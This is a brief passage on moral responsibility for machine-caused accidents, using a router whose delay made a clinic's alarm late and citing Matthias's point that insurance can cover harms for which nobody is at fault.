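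Some delays may still happen that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. But the router doesn't become blameworthy just because nobody else is, since it can't understand a complaint or explain what it did. Matthias points out that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance. An insurer could compensate the clinic for its late alarm without deciding whether the router was an agent.
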